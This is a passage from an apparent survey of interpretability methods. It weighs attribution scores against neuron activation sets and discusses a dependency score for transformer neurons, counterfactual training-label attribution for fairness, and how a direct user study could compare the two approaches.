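A language model and a human expert also described eight groups of neurons from the same attribution data. Their descriptions of input attributions scored about equally (0.77 for the model and 0.78 for the human), but the model did better on output contributions (0.81 against 0.65). The model's scores are the best of 20 attempts, which favours it. Both worked from attributions, so the comparison doesn't test whether attributions lead to better descriptions than activating texts do. The descriptions were also based on questions about capitals, so we can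 learn little from them about what the neurons do in other texts.

### Set size inside an attribution score

Some attribution scores already include how often a unit is active. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, estimate how much an earlier unit *s* influences a later MLP neuron *i* across many inputs:

$$\mathcal{R}_{s \to i} = (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_s)^2\ \text{Var}(\hat{c}_s)$$

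Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ contains the later neuron's incoming weights, $\mathbf{u}_s$ is the vector that the earlier unit adds to the residual stream when active, and $\hat{c}_s$ is the earlier unit's activation after normalisation. The score is high if the two vectors are aligned and the earlier unit's activation varies a lot.

If a unit with set size *p* is either off or on at a fixed strength *h*, its variance is $h^2 p(1-p)$. This is zero for a unit that is always on or always off, and highest for one that is on for half of the inputs. For example, a unit that is on for half of the inputs at strength 1 has a variance of 0.25. One that is on for one input in 1,000 at strength 10 has a variance of about 0.1, although it has ten times as much influence when it fires. Rare units can therefore rank low by this score even if they are decisive for a few inputs. A unit's activation set would show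 which inputs those are.

The score identified small groups of influential units in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. When the researchers replaced all other earlier activations and attention outputs with their averages, most later neurons kept nearly the same activations. Doing this in every layer at once left the models' ability to predict text largely unchanged, as long as the groups weren't too small. These results support using alignment and activation statistics together to find connections, but they don't show that activation statistics alone would be enough.

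### Retrieving training examples by on/off pattern

Researchers can also attribute a prediction to training examples instead of input features. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) look for a few training labels that, if changed, would change the prediction for one person. If a woman's predicted low income depends on a handful of possibly biased labels, she has reason to question the prediction.

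Testing every combination of labels would take far too long, so the researchers rank training examples and change the labels at the top of the list. They combine two scores. One comes from a linear regression on the training data, which has an exact formula for how much each label affects a prediction. The other compares the network's on/off patterns for the person and for each training example:

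$$\text{Sim}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') = \text{share of hidden units with the same on/off state for } \mathbf{x} \text{ and } \mathbf{x}'$$

In practice, units in layers closer to the output count more. Unlike Jaccard similarity, pattern similarity also counts units that are off for both inputs. In the eight-input table, *a* and *e* have no active unit in common, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. But U3 is off for both, so their pattern similarity is 1/3.

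The researchers tested the method on seven datasets common in fairness research. For the three smallest, they allowed only one label to change and could check every possibility. A suitable label existed for 65 of the 313 people they tested. The table shows how many of these cases they found with each ranking within a limited number of attempts.

| Ranking | Salary | Student | German credit | Total |
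|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All existing cases** | 3 | 24 | 38 | 65 |
| **Both scores** | 3 | 20 | 38 | 61 |
| **Linear regression only** | 3 | 18 | 38 | 59 |
| **On/off patterns only** | 1 | 15 | 34 | 50 |
| **Distance between inputs** | 3 | 10 | 15 | 28 |
| **Random choice** | 1 | 13 | 17 | 31 |

On/off patterns found many more cases than the distance between the inputs did, so they contain information about which training examples the network treats alike. But adding them to the regression score found only two more cases. The regression performed strongly even though it doesn't use the trained network. The combination sometimes needed fewer attempts. On the German credit data, both rankings succeeded on the first attempt for 20 people, and on the second attempt the combination found 12 more cases, compared with 7 for regression alone.

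Kim and colleagues used small networks, with two hidden layers of 4 to 32 units. In a large network, almost every input would have its own on/off pattern. The share of units that match between two inputs would still vary, but if most units are off for most inputs, most of the matches would be units that are off for both.

### A global view or only correlation

The main argument for adding activation sets is that they show what a unit does outside the case under study. Attributions for questions about state capitals can identify the neurons behind the answer "Austin", but not the other texts in which those neurons fire. Anyone who plans to switch off a unit needs to know where else it fires. If a ReLU unit's activation set is defined with a threshold of zero, switching off the unit can't change the output for any input outside the set, because the unit is already zero there. In the eight-input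 table, switching off U3 can affect only *c* and *d*.

In a language model, this guarantee covers only texts in which the unit never fires, because a unit that fires on one token can affect later tokens. The guarantee also doesn't apply if researchers raise the activation, as in most steering, or replace it with its average. In many current models, units have no exact off state, so a unit below the threshold can still have a small effect.

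One reply is that attribution can be global too. Researchers can average attributions over many inputs, as Arora and colleagues did with their sentence pairs, and Knittel and Pfister's score doesn't depend on a particular task. An activation set is also only as broad as its sample. The remaining difference is partly in compute. A single forward pass gives the activations of all units, while attribution also needs a backward pass for each output of interest. A researcher who doesn't yet know which outputs matter can therefore start with activation sets.

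Critics can object that activation sets provide only correlations. If most photographs of tench in a sample show a person holding the fish, a unit that responds to hands could have an activation set full of tench. Overlap between two features' activation sets is also weak evidence that the features are connected. When Balcells and colleagues switched off earlier features, overlap was only weakly related to the causal effects. Arad and colleagues' results also show that a feature can have a clear and correctly described activation set but be useless for steering.

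The input causes the activation, because the network computes one from the other, so not everything about activation sets is correlation. But the set alone doesn't show which property of the input matters. Researchers can test this by changing the input, as Geva and colleagues did when they deleted single words, or narrow it down with input attribution. Activation sets also can't show how the unit affects the output, which requires separate evidence.

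### What a direct test would involve

A direct test would give one group of people attributions for a model's outputs, and another group the same attributions plus the activation sets of the most important units. Both groups would then make checkable predictions, such as how the output changes when researchers edit the input or switch off a unit. The groups should have equal time, and a third group should receive examples from unrelated units, because extra material can make an explanation more convincing without making it more useful. A language model could replace the participants in a larger version.

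None of the studies above makes this comparison. Achtibat and colleagues come closest, with a user study in which they report advantages for their method over ordinary attribution maps. But their method changes both the maps and the examples, and it chooses the examples by relevance rather than activation. The advantages could therefore come from its separate map for each channel, so they don't show that activation sets help.

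Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a combination, but they measure how well a language model's descriptions fit a unit, not how well anyone understands a prediction. Kim and colleagues measure the added value of on/off patterns most directly and find a gain of two cases out of 65. However, their baseline is a regression on training labels, so this small gain is little evidence of what activation sets would add to a saliency map or a circuit.
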